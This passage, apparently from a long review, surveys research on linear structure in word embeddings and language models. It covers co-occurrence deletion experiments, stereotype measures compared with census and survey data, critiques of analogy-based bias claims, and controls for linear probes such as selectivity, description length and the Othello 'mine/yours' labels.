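Finley and colleagues suggested that a few pronouns account for the gender offset. The Google list for male and female words includes *he*, *she*, *his* and *her*, so the strict deletion also removed sentences like "the king raised his sword". Accuracy on this relation was still 72.9%. Those four pronouns therefore can't be the only source of the regularity, although other cues, such as *himself* and *Mrs*, remained in the text.

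Accuracy fell sharply for some relations, by a third on capitals worldwide and by nearly half on cities and states. The deletion may have put some right answers at a disadvantage. It removed every sentence with *Madrid* and *Spain* but kept those with *Barcelona* and *Spain*, and the embedding trained without the pairs ranked *Barcelona* and *Valencia* highest and *Madrid* fifth as the Spanish counterpart of Canberra. The correct word usually stayed close. Across the six Google relations, it was among the nearest 50 words in 79% of cases even after the strict deletion, compared with 86% before.

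All these scores come from the standard analogy test, which can't distinguish a shared offset from plain similarity between C and D. Chiang and colleagues also plotted countries and capitals on their first two principal components. The lines between them looked much the same after the deletion, but as Schluter argued, almost any two well-separated groups produce a plot like this. The experiment shows that most of the analogy score doesn't depend on direct co-occurrence. Nobody measured whether the offsets of the correct pairs remained more parallel than those of shuffled pairs.

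### Traces across the vocabulary

Deleting a sentence removes all the co-occurrences in it, including many that have nothing to do with the relation. Korchinski and colleagues instead took a table of co-occurrences from Wikipedia and zeroed only the entries for the related pairs. They did this for one relation at a time and then for all relations together, and the analogy scores hardly changed.

Their attribute model explains why. Take a language with eight independent attributes, all of strength 0.5, and one word for each of the 256 combinations. Each attribute then forms a component of log *M* with a strength of 140.6. *King* and *queen* differ only in gender and share seven attributes, so their entry is

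$$7\log 1.5+\log 0.5=2.15$$

Setting this entry to zero, along with the entries for the other 127 pairs that differ only in gender, raises the strength of the gender component slightly, to 142.8, and lowers the strengths of the other seven to 138.5. The gender component gets stronger because the large entry for *king* and *queen* had made the two words more alike. The pattern of each component stays exactly the same, so an embedding that keeps these eight components still has perfect parallelograms.

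Gender barely changes because *king* and *queen* also differ in how often they appear with each of the other 254 words, and the deletion does not change those entries. In general, Korchinski and colleagues show that deleting one partner per word can change a component's strength by at most about the square root of the vocabulary size, while the strengths grow in proportion to the vocabulary size. With 10,000 words, strengths of around 10,000 would change by at most about 100.

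The deletion adds weak new components, with a strength of 2.1 in this example. They don't harm the analogies until the embedding has enough dimensions to include them. This is why analogies eventually broke down at high dimensions in both the simulations and the Wikipedia table.

The argument holds only for attributes that affect many words. Gender and tense do, but "belongs to Portugal" affects a much smaller group, such as *Lisbon*, *Porto* and *Portuguese*. Its component is weaker and depends more on the sentences that mention Lisbon and Portugal together. This could be another reason Chiang and colleagues found larger losses for capitals than for nationality adjectives, though they didn't test it.

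The circle of months also survives such a deletion. Karkada and colleagues took a Wikipedia table for 25,000 words and set all 144 month-with-month entries to the value expected by chance. In the resulting 1,000-dimensional embedding, the dot products between the months' vectors came close to the original values of those entries, so the rest of the table held enough information to approximately recover them.

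Seasonal words such as *ski* and *beach* make this possible, because each one appears more with some months than with others. Suppose *H* such words have peaks spread evenly over the year, and the entry for a month at angle θ and a word with its peak at angle φ is cos(θ − φ). Comparing the rows of months *m* and *n* over these words gives

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\cos(\theta_m-\varphi_h)\cos(\theta_n-\varphi_h)=\frac{H}{2}\cos(\theta_m-\theta_n)$$

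for any *H* of three or more. The similarity between two months then depends only on the gap between them, exactly as it would on a circle, although the calculation never uses a count of two months together.

Karkada and colleagues checked this with a small table containing only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words, again leaving out the entries that pair one month with another. The months came out in the right order. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words from *one* to *seventeen*, the order was wrong, so the extra words need to vary with the season. With up to 100 seasonal words, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of their number.

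The researchers scored words for seasonality using the known order of the months, which weakens this check by favoring words that fit the circle. The deletion in the full vocabulary is the stronger result because it involved no such selection, but it depends on compression. An embedding with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the altered table exactly, including the deleted entries. With 1,000 dimensions, the embedding can't represent such exceptions and keeps the broad seasonal pattern instead.

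### Finding the documents behind an association

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues measured an association, then searched for the documents that produced it, rather than choosing sentences in advance. For science words such as *physics* and arts words such as *poetry*, they measured how much closer each word lies to male words than to female words. The score is the science words' average minus the arts words' average, divided by the standard deviation across all of these words. A score of zero would mean no association, and GloVe vectors trained on 20 years of *New York Times* articles scored 1.14.

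Retraining without each of the 1.4 million articles in turn would take far too long, so Brunet and colleagues estimated the effect of each deletion:

1. Subtract the article's co-occurrence counts from the full table.
2. Hold the neighbor vectors and the constants fixed, so that each word's vector can be adjusted separately.
3. Estimate the new vector of each test word that appears in the article.
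4. Recalculate the association score.

The third step uses the formula

$$\tilde v_w\approx v_w-Q_w^{-1}\big[g_w(\tilde X)-g_w(X)\big]$$

where *X* is the table of counts and *X̃* is the table without the article. The vector *g* gives the slope of the training error for word *w*, and the matrix *Q* gives its curvature. The formula moves the vector to about where the error would be lowest on the new counts.

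To check the estimates, they deleted articles and retrained the model. They deleted sets of articles because the effect of a single article is lost in the random variation between training runs. They tested two associations in each of two collections, the *Times* and Simple English Wikipedia. In all four cases the estimates accounted for at least 98.5% of the variance in the measured scores, although they understated the size of the change when the association reversed. Deleting the 1,000 *Times* articles with the largest estimated contributions, 0.07% of the collection, reversed the association, while deleting 10,000 random articles never changed the score significantly.

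The articles that contributed most to the score in GloVe vectors also affected it in word2vec vectors, which are trained by a different method. When Brunet and colleagues deleted the top 10,000, under 1% of the collection, the word2vec score fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Analogy accuracy didn't change significantly.

This result need not conflict with the deletions that barely affected the analogies, because the two experiments select text differently and measure different things. An analogy score averages over hundreds or thousands of questions and depends on broad components. The association score uses only 32 words, and a few articles can change the vector of a rare word. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained *hers*, and *astronomy* and *hers* are the rarest words in their groups. So part of the large effect comes from a weakness of the score. But the articles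 also shifted the science and arts words along a separately calculated gender direction, which suggests that the effect isn't only an artifact of that score.

The effects of most of the influential articles made sense to a human reader. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the association, and an article on the obstacles facing women in astronomy weakened it. Some influential articles contained none of the 16 science and arts test words, only related words and male or female terms. They affected *physics* indirectly, through words that appear near both *physics* and the male or female terms, much as *ski* helps to place *December*. A search limited to sentences that mention both *physics* and *he* would miss these articles.

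The retraining is good causal evidence that these articles raised the score in this collection, but it doesn't show that they contain all of the collection's gender associations. An article's contribution depends on the rest of the text, and deleting well-chosen articles can bring the average to zero while individual words remain strongly associated with men or women.

### Frequency and linear maps in language models

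Nobody has made comparable deletions from the training text of a large language model to see how they affect the model's linear structure. The closest evidence is in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, by Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025). They counted facts in the training text without changing it. Lee and colleagues list the paper as the only empirical study of when linear representations hold.

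Merullo and colleagues studied 24 factual relations, such as a country's largest city. For each relation, they fitted one matrix and one constant that turn the hidden state for the subject into the hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. This map is more flexible than a shared offset because the matrix can also stretch and rotate the hidden state. They then used the map to edit the subject's hidden state, for example to change a model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument from *trumpet* to *guitar*. They measured linearity by the share of edits that worked.

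The researchers studied two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. OLMo's developers publish its training data and saved versions from different stages of training, so the researchers could count how often each subject and object had appeared together by each stage. The edits tended to work better for pairs that had appeared together more often, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlations with the separate frequencies of subjects and objects were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59.

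Edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model. This was true both early and late in training, so longer training alone doesn't explain the pattern. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits worked. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only 21 times on average, so the model can evidently recall rare facts without one consistent linear map. For eight commonsense relations, such as the outside color of fruits, the correlation was only 0.42.

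Merullo and colleagues also tested the relationship in reverse, using how well the linear maps worked to predict frequencies in the training text. For relations they hadn't used to fit the predictor, their estimates of an object's frequency were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Their estimates of how often a subject and object appeared together were barely better than guessing the average. So co-occurrence tracks linearity well across whole relations but much less well for individual pairs.

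Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, and the deletion experiments give good reason to be cautious about making one. In static embeddings, too, relations whose words often appear together tend to score higher. But when Chiang and colleagues deleted every direct co-occurrence, the capitals of well-known countries still scored 52.4%, six times as high as currencies scored with no sentences deleted. Famous countries and capitals appear in a great deal of other text, and that text may matter more than the sentences they share.

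Direct mentions could matter more in a language model, because "The capital of Portugal is Lisbon" trains the model on exactly the prediction it later has to make. To test this, researchers would have to delete such sentences and retrain the model, which Merullo and colleagues say costs too much. Chiang and colleagues needed 83 days on one machine to train 184 word embeddings, and OLMo's training text is about 800 times as long as theirs. Smaller language models would be cheaper to retrain, but the higher threshold for the smaller OLMo model suggests the results might not carry over to larger ones.

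## Comparison with human judgments and social statistics

Deleting text and retraining can show where an association in an embedding comes from, but not whether it matches anything outside the text. To test that, researchers compare word positions with data not used in training, such as people's ratings of the same words or census records of who does which job.

### Placing words on a scale

The overall similarity of two vectors is too blunt for this comparison, because it combines every way in which two things can be alike. Dolphins and alligators are about the same size, for example, but alligators are far more dangerous. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, separated such features by building an axis from opposites. For size, they took three words for each end and averaged the nine differences between them.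 With *P* standing for *large*, *big* and *huge*, and *Q* for *small*, *little* and *tiny*, the axis *a* and a word's position on it are

$$a=\frac19\sum_{p\in P}\sum_{q\in Q}(v_p-v_q),\qquad \text{position}(w)=\frac{v_w\cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

Suppose the size axis is (3, 4), the danger axis is (4, −3), *dolphin* is at (2, 1) and *alligator* is at (6, −2). Projected onto the size axis, both animals are at 2, but on the danger axis the dolphin is at 1 and the alligator is at 6. The axes are chosen without using the human ratings, so a good match between the positions and the ratings can't come from fitting the axes to the ratings.

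Grand and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, including animals by size and cities by cost. For each one, 25 people in the United States rated up to 50 items on a sliding scale. With GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text, the median correlation between the items' positions and their average ratings was 0.47. The positions typically put 65% of pairs of items in the same order as the ratings did, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender, but −0.15 for cities by cost and −0.12 for professions by whether the work is indoors or outdoors.

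When Grand and colleagues split the raters into two halves, the halves typically correlated at 0.94, so disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the modest median. Adjusting for their disagreement raises the median only to 0.52, which corresponds to 27% of the variance that any prediction could account for. A few obvious cases, such as whales and mice, don't explain the successes either. In the 32 combinations with statistically significant results, the median correlation was 0.61, and it was still 0.47 after the researchers removed the ten most extreme items.

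The subtraction was essential, because using only one end of each scale, such as the average of *large*, *big* and *huge*, gave a median correlation of 0.06. But this doesn't show that the nine differences are parallel. The average cosine between each difference and the mean of the other eight was 0.533, compared with 0.095 for differences that belong to another feature. Much of that gap arises because differences such as *large* minus *small* and *large* minus *tiny* share a word. Even if the six word vectors were mutually perpendicular and equal in length, the average cosine would be 0.43. The results are therefore better evidence that the feature can be read along a direction than that the offsets are parallel.

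A poor match is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing from the text or the axis may be badly placed. The training formula also allows the space to be rescaled, which can change the answer. Doubling the second coordinate of every word vector in the example changes the size axis to (3, 8). The dolphin's position becomes 2.6 and the alligator's −1.6, so dolphins now appear larger. Real embeddings differ for many other reasons, and the median correlation was 0.41 with fastText vectors and 0.33 with word2vec.

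Some features may also be harder to learn from text than others. Grand and colleagues recovered gender and danger for every category they paired with them, but intelligence for only some. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared large language models with human ratings of about 4,442 words and found that models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor features but not sensorimotor ones. The distinction isn't absolute, because Grand and colleagues recovered size, a perceptual feature, well for animals.

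Grand and colleagues also argue that because readers and listeners pick up co-occurrence patterns, any knowledge contained in those patterns must be part of what people know about words. This inference is open to doubt because the correlations show only that the information is available in text. A person who knows that elephants are bigger than mice may have learned it by looking at them.

### Class, gender and occupation

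Sociologists have used the same method to study the associations of groups they can no longer interview. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, built a class axis from pairs such as *rich* minus *poor*, and similar axes for gender and race. They then asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items, including steak, jazz and nurses, on each scale. These are the correlations between the ratings and the words' positions:

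| Training text | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books, 2000–2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The weak result for race in books may come partly from the axis. The books had been converted to lowercase, so *black* minus *white* also captures the difference between the colors.

An axis can match human ratings this well and still account for very little of the variance in an embedding. In the 2018 preprint of *The Geometry of Culture*, the gender axis accounts for 0.57% of the variance in the Google News vectors. The average for 300 perpendicular directions is 0.33%, and even the strongest single direction accounts for only 3.65%.

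To check the method on older text, Kozlowski and colleagues used ratings from the 1950s, in which 30 college students judged several hundred words on 20 scales. The words' positions in an embedding trained on books from that decade correlated significantly with the ratings on all 20 scales. Six correlations exceeded 0.60, including those for *good*–*bad* and *kind*–*cruel*. The correlations were generally weaker on scales where the students rated most words near the middle, such as *rounded*–*angular*.

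Kozlowski and colleagues then trained a separate embedding on books from each decade of the twentieth century and measured the angles between the class axis and other axes. Most of these angles changed little, but education went from a weak connection with wealth around 1900 to the closest of all by the 1990s. In the first half of the century, that connection depended on refinement. Among words equally associated with refinement, those more associated with education were on average slightly less associated with wealth. By the end of the century, education was associated with wealth independently of refinement.

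Throughout the century, the books associated wealth slightly more with femininity, even though men in the United States earned more and controlled more wealth. In the first decade, the nouns farthest toward the rich end included *perfume*, *jewels* and *gems*, all strongly feminine. Kozlowski and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Thorstein Veblen's observation that rich men displayed their wealth through their wives and daughters. The axis seems to reflect what people wrote about rather than who owned the wealth.

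Ratings and text can agree and still both be misleading about history. Black musicians in Detroit helped create techno in the 1980s, but the 2018 preprint reports that techno fell toward the white end of the race axis in both the survey and the Google News vectors.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared the vectors directly with census figures. They averaged the vectors of words for men into one point *m* and those of words for women into another point *f*. An occupation's score is its distance from *m* minus its distance from *f*, so a positive score means that it lies closer to the words for women. This is nearly an axis projection, because for squared distances

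$$\lVert v_w-m\rVert^2-\lVert v_w-f\rVert^2=2\,v_w\cdot(f-m)+\lVert m\rVert^2-\lVert f\rVert^2$$

and the last two terms are the same for every occupation.

In the Google News vectors, women's share of each occupation in 2015, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 46% of the variance in these scores. Occupations with about equal numbers of men and women had scores near zero. In embeddings of historical text, the scores were significantly related to census shares in every decade from 1910 to 1990. The average score moved toward zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women entered more occupations. Two quantities that each trend in one direction for decades will be correlated even if they are unrelated, so the comparisons across occupations within each decade are better evidence.

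The vectors matched people's opinions about occupations more closely than they matched employment. Garg and colleagues also had ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women. For the same occupations, the ratings accounted for 66% of the variance in the embedding scores and census shares for 41%. When they used both as predictors, the ratings remained significant and the census shares did not. This suggests that the training text describes occupations much as people imagine them. Employment is still relevant, because people's stereotypes partly reflect who does a job.

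A high association score can come from a coincidence of spelling and have nothing to do with human judgments or social statistics. When Garg and colleagues listed the occupations closest to white Americans' last names, *smith* came first because Smith is also a common last name. They left *smith* out of their statistical analysis.

### Relations as people judge them

The parallelogram concerns pairs of words, whereas a match on a scale involves one word at a time. If the parallelogram holds, people should find the relations in two pairs similar when the pairs' offsets are similar. Rumelhart and Abrahamson had tested this only with animal names. For *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), Chen, Peterson and Griffiths collected at least ten ratings for each of about 6,200 comparisons covering ten kinds of relation. Participants saw two word pairs and rated how similar their relations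 were from 1 to 7.

Cosines between offsets predicted the ratings best for relations between a user or an action and an object, such as *soldier* and *gun*. They did not predict the ratings at all for similar words (*car*, *auto*), opposites (*old*, *young*) and things paired with a property they lack (*fire*, *cold*). Chen and colleagues suggest that synonyms have a short offset, which can point in any direction. With opposites, swapping the words reverses the offset but leaves them just as opposite. Using the distance between the offsets, which also takes their lengths into account, improved the predictions for opposites and missing properties. Predictions based on distance were also very good for places and times and the things associated with them, such as *library* and *book*.

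Chen and colleagues then argued that no embedding could fully reproduce human judgments, because every distance obeys two rules that people break. The first rule is symmetry, which requires the distance from *x* to *y* to equal the distance from *y* to *x*. They showed each of 500 comparisons in one order to some people and in the reverse order to others. The order made a statistically significant difference in 77 of them, when chance alone would produce about 25. For example, people gave an average rating of 4.76 when they saw *angry* and *smile* before *exhausted* and *run*, but 2.36 when they saw the pairs in the opposite order. In the first order, both pairs seem to match a state with something that people in that state would rather avoid. A reader who starts with *exhausted* and *run* may think instead that running causes exhaustion, which has no parallel in the other pair because smiling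 doesn't cause anger.

The other rule is the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third:

$$d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z)$$

Chen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of three word pairs in which they expected the first pair to match the second and the second to match the third, but the first not to match the third. In one set, *nurse* and *patient* match *mother* and *baby* because both involve care. *Mother* and *baby* match *frog* and *tadpole* because both are parent and offspring, but *nurse* and *patient* have little in common with *frog* and *tadpole*. Across the 12 sets, people gave the two good analogies average ratings of 5.44 and 5.43, and the bad one 2.99. The cosines between word2vec or GloVe offsets did not differ significantly among the three analogies.

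The evidence against symmetry is strong, because the cosine or distance between two fixed offsets is the same in either order. Whether the ratings violate the triangle inequality depends on how they are converted into distances. Subtracting each rating from 7 gives distances of 1.56, 1.57 and 4.01, which violate the inequality. Adding 1 to each distance preserves their order but removes the violation. The inequality also constrains real offsets very little. If two offsets are each 73 degrees from a third, the average that Fournier and colleagues measured for inflections, they can be up to 146 degrees from each other.

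The two embeddings fail to separate good analogies from bad ones regardless of any of this. *Mother* and *baby* are related in several ways, and the other pair in the analogy determines which relation is relevant, but a static embedding has only one offset for all of these relations.

### Programmers, homemakers and doctors

The most famous claim about stereotypes in embeddings comes from the standard analogy method, which excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) reported the analogy in its title from the Google News vectors. Many people have since cited it as proof that the embedding associates programming with men, but the method could not have returned *computer programmer* for *woman*.

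Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, ran such questions on the same vectors with and without the exclusion:

| Question | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

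The familiar answer *nurse* appears with *he* and *she* but not with *man* and *woman*. Nissim and colleagues conclude that it is unfair to call an embedding biased for not answering *doctor* when the program forbids that answer. They also ask what an unbiased answer would be if *doctor* isn't allowed. "He is to actor as she is to what?" has a correct answer, *actress*, but English has no feminine form of *doctor*.

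Another problem is that the ranking does not depend on how masculine *computer programmer* is. As Levy and Goldberg pointed out, the arithmetic amounts to a search for a word that is similar to *computer programmer* and *woman* and dissimilar to *man*. *Homemaker* can rank first because it is a feminine word close enough to *computer programmer*, even if *computer programmer* is neutral.

Linzen found that without the rule, the program usually repeats an input word whatever the question, so it also answers *king* to "man is to king as woman is to what?" The answer *doctor* therefore doesn't show that the embedding is free of stereotypes. By the same reasoning, the answer *king* would show that the vectors don't associate kings with men.

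Bolukbasi and colleagues' second method didn't require choosing an occupation in advance. It searches for pairs of nearby words whose offset points the same way as the one between *he* and *she*, or another such pair. It can't return *doctor* for *doctor* either, because the offset between a word and itself is zero and has no direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues searched only the 50,000 most frequent words, a limit that excluded *gynecologist* and *computer programmer*. The method then pairs *doctor* with *midwife*, but when Nissim and colleagues removed the limit, it paired *doctor* with *gynecologist*.

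Researchers also decide which questions to ask and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues examined three versions of a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues on racial and religious stereotypes. In the first version, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed their questions. They reported that black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police, but the program had returned *police* for black people. In a later version, some reported answers were far down the program's list, such as *servicemen*, at an average position of 212, and *warzone*, at 7,172. A researcher who can choose from that many words can find a stereotype about almost any group.

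### Scoring a word directly

The association tests that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017 avoid these problems because they don't search for an answer. To find out whether *doctor* leans toward men or women, they compare its own vector with a set *F* of feminine words and a set *M* of masculine ones:

$$s(w)=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}\cos(v_w,v_x)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{y\in M}\cos(v_w,v_y)$$

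If all vectors have length 1, this equals the dot product of the word's vector with the difference between the average feminine vector and the average masculine one, so it is another projection onto a gender axis, up to a constant factor. No word has to be excluded, and a neutral word can score zero.

A full test compares two groups of words, such as science and arts, and produces the score that Brunet and colleagues traced to particular newspaper articles. The human data come from the implicit association test, which measures how much faster people sort words when two categories, such as science and men, share a response key. Kozlowski and colleagues report that Caliskan and colleagues found a strong association between words' positions relative to gendered or racial labels and the results of implicit association tests.

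Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases, but they object to using analogies to measure them. The association tests, the surveys and the census comparisons provide much better evidence. These methods still depend on the researcher's choice of words, but a poor choice in one test can't explain why several sets of vectors and several kinds of human data lead to the same conclusion.

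The agreement shows that the text contains these associations and that simple vector operations can recover them without a model that reasons about doctors or gender. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes the same argument about geography. Averaging the static vectors of the words in a place's name predicted its latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, although no network had processed the name. The agreement doesn't show whether a model uses an association. A program that ranks job applicants could take these vectors as input and either ignore the gender axis or rely on it heavily, and the vectors would match the census equally well either way.

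## Trained probes and the controls they need

Researchers built the gender, class and size axes from a few words they chose by hand. To train a probe, a program instead uses hundreds or thousands of labeled examples to find the direction that best predicts the labels. This makes probes more powerful than offsets, but a good score is harder to interpret.

### Fitting the direction

To fit a linear probe for latitude, a researcher runs a list of place names through a language model, saves the hidden state for each name and looks up each place's latitude. The program then finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize

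$$\sum_{i}\,(y_i-w\cdot h_i-b)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where *h*ᵢ is the hidden state for name *i* and *y*ᵢ is its latitude. The last term penalizes large weights, and the method is known as ridge regression. For a property with categories, such as part of speech, the probe computes one weighted sum per category and picks the highest.

The score has to come from names that the program didn't use to fit the probe. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, has 4,096 entries. Without the penalty, a probe with that many weights can generally fit any labels, even random numbers, for up to 4,097 names.

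Offset arithmetic takes a step from a single pair, such as *man* and *woman*, and tests whether the same step works for another pair. Unlike training a probe, this involves no search. A probe can therefore succeed where no shared offset exists, as it did in the toy embedding whose two gender offsets had a cosine of −0.6.

### Random labels and untrained networks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the vectors and how much from the probe. They trained probes to sort words into 45 parts of speech using vectors from ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. For comparison, they invented a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keeps it the same in every sentence. For example, *run* might always be an adverb. Because the labels are random, a probe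 can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

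The large network gains a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. It also often mislabeled *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, which the linear probe rarely did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected a plural ending and a name separately and combined them. If so, the network built the category itself instead of reading it from the vectors.

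They also probed a network whose recurrent layers had random weights, on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe scored 96.3% on it, almost the same as the 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer, so most of this accuracy requires no training in how to use context. Selectivity was only 20.6 for the untrained network, compared with 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the untrained network's probe relied more on recognizing individual words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same kind of control to probes for sentiment, parts of speech and the coordinates of places.

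Selectivity is a useful warning about memorization, but it isn't a pure measure of the probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no trained weights solves the control task for every word in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels changed substantially between a trained and an untrained model, so it can't depend on the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's figures imply the same, since their linear probe scored 75.7% on random labels with the untrained network and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer.

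### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how easily a probe reaches its accuracy. Imagine that two people both have the vectors, but only one has the labels and has to send them to the other in as few bits as possible. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Send the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. With 45 parts of speech, each label costs about 5.5 bits.
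2. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe to encode the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits.
4. Repeat with larger batches until all the labels have arrived.

Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the probe gives it a probability of one half, but only 0.014 bits if the probability is 0.99. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits. Random labels continue to take many bits because the probe can't predict a word's label until it has been trained on that word.

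The difference is clearest in ELMo's bottom layer, which has one fixed vector per word. There a neural network probe scored 96.3% on the random labels and 93.7% on the real ones. A fixed vector can't show whether *run* is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence, but the random labels never depend on the sentence. Judged by accuracy, the vectors appear to encode the random labels better than the real ones. Message length gives the opposite, more sensible result, with 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. In the next layer up, the lengths were 515 and 96. Without the vectors, either message would take about 5,100 kilobits.

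Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of tests, probes for parts of speech scored 97.8% on ELMo's first trained layer and 95.7% on an untrained version, but the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The comparison can depend on how the length is computed, though. Voita and Titov also used a method that directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, this method gave the untrained network a slightly shorter length than ELMo's second layer (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the batch method gave it a longer one (65 against 55).

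### Mine and yours

A probe can also fail because the researcher has chosen the wrong labels. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022) they reported that non-linear probes recovered the board from its hidden states better than linear ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network and changed the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move:

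| Probe | Labels | Lowest layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

A linear probe on an untrained network scored at most 37%, and always guessing the likeliest state of each square scored 61.8%.

A little arithmetic explains why the labels matter. Let ownership be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let turn be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. With black as 1 and white as −1,

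$$\text{color}=\text{ownership}\times\text{turn}$$

No weighted sum of ownership and turn gives the right color in all four cases, so a linear probe can't compute color from them, but a non-linear probe can because it can in effect multiply them. The linear probe's 75% accuracy is roughly what it could get without any information about color. Averaged over a full game, about 46% of the squares are empty, so a probe that recognizes the empty squares and guesses the rest would score about 73%.

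The low score was therefore accurate for the black and white labels, but it did not show that the network has no linear representation of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) changed the labels in the same way and found accuracies from 90.8% to 99.5%. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and matched their features to the board without labels, with up to 99% accuracy.

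A researcher who tries enough definitions of a feature may also find one that fits only by chance. Chance is not a plausible explanation for 99.6% accuracy, and Nanda and colleagues had further evidence. When they added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position. Its predictions without the change averaged 2.72 errors when compared with the same altered board. Late in the game, however, the network often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the complete board right, so it may not always need everything the probe can read.

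### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether models trained on ordinary text represent where places are and when historical figures died. They trained probes on the Llama-2 models' hidden states for the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. Linear probes predicted the places' coordinates with an R² of 0.88 in the smallest model and 0.91 in the largest, and the figures' years of death with an R² of 0.79 and 0.84. Non-linear probes did hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models learn more than superficial statistics and have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

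They also described how such a result could mislead. Suppose the hidden state contains no geography except one feature per country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. The probe can then use each country's average latitude as the weight of its feature:

$$\text{predicted latitude}(x)=\sum_{c}\,(\text{average latitude of country }c)\times[x\text{ is in }c]$$

This puts every French town at the center of France. The result looks like a map, but the countries' positions come from the labels, not the model.

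To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so chance is 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The predictions were in roughly the right direction but not the right position. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, because features for larger regions could produce the same result.

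None of the controls so far rules out that the regularity is real and learned but consists of vocabulary. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares its probes with a classifier that sees only short sequences of letters from the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark in training, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences. Barenholtz went further and replaced the hidden states with static word embeddings, keeping the original probes and test items.

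The averaged word vectors that predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 also predicted years of death, with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. The words that appear near place names are a likely source of the signal. Thousands of them vary with longitude, though no single word is enough to specify it. For example, the vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, and those of western places to American universities such as *ucla* and *purdue*.

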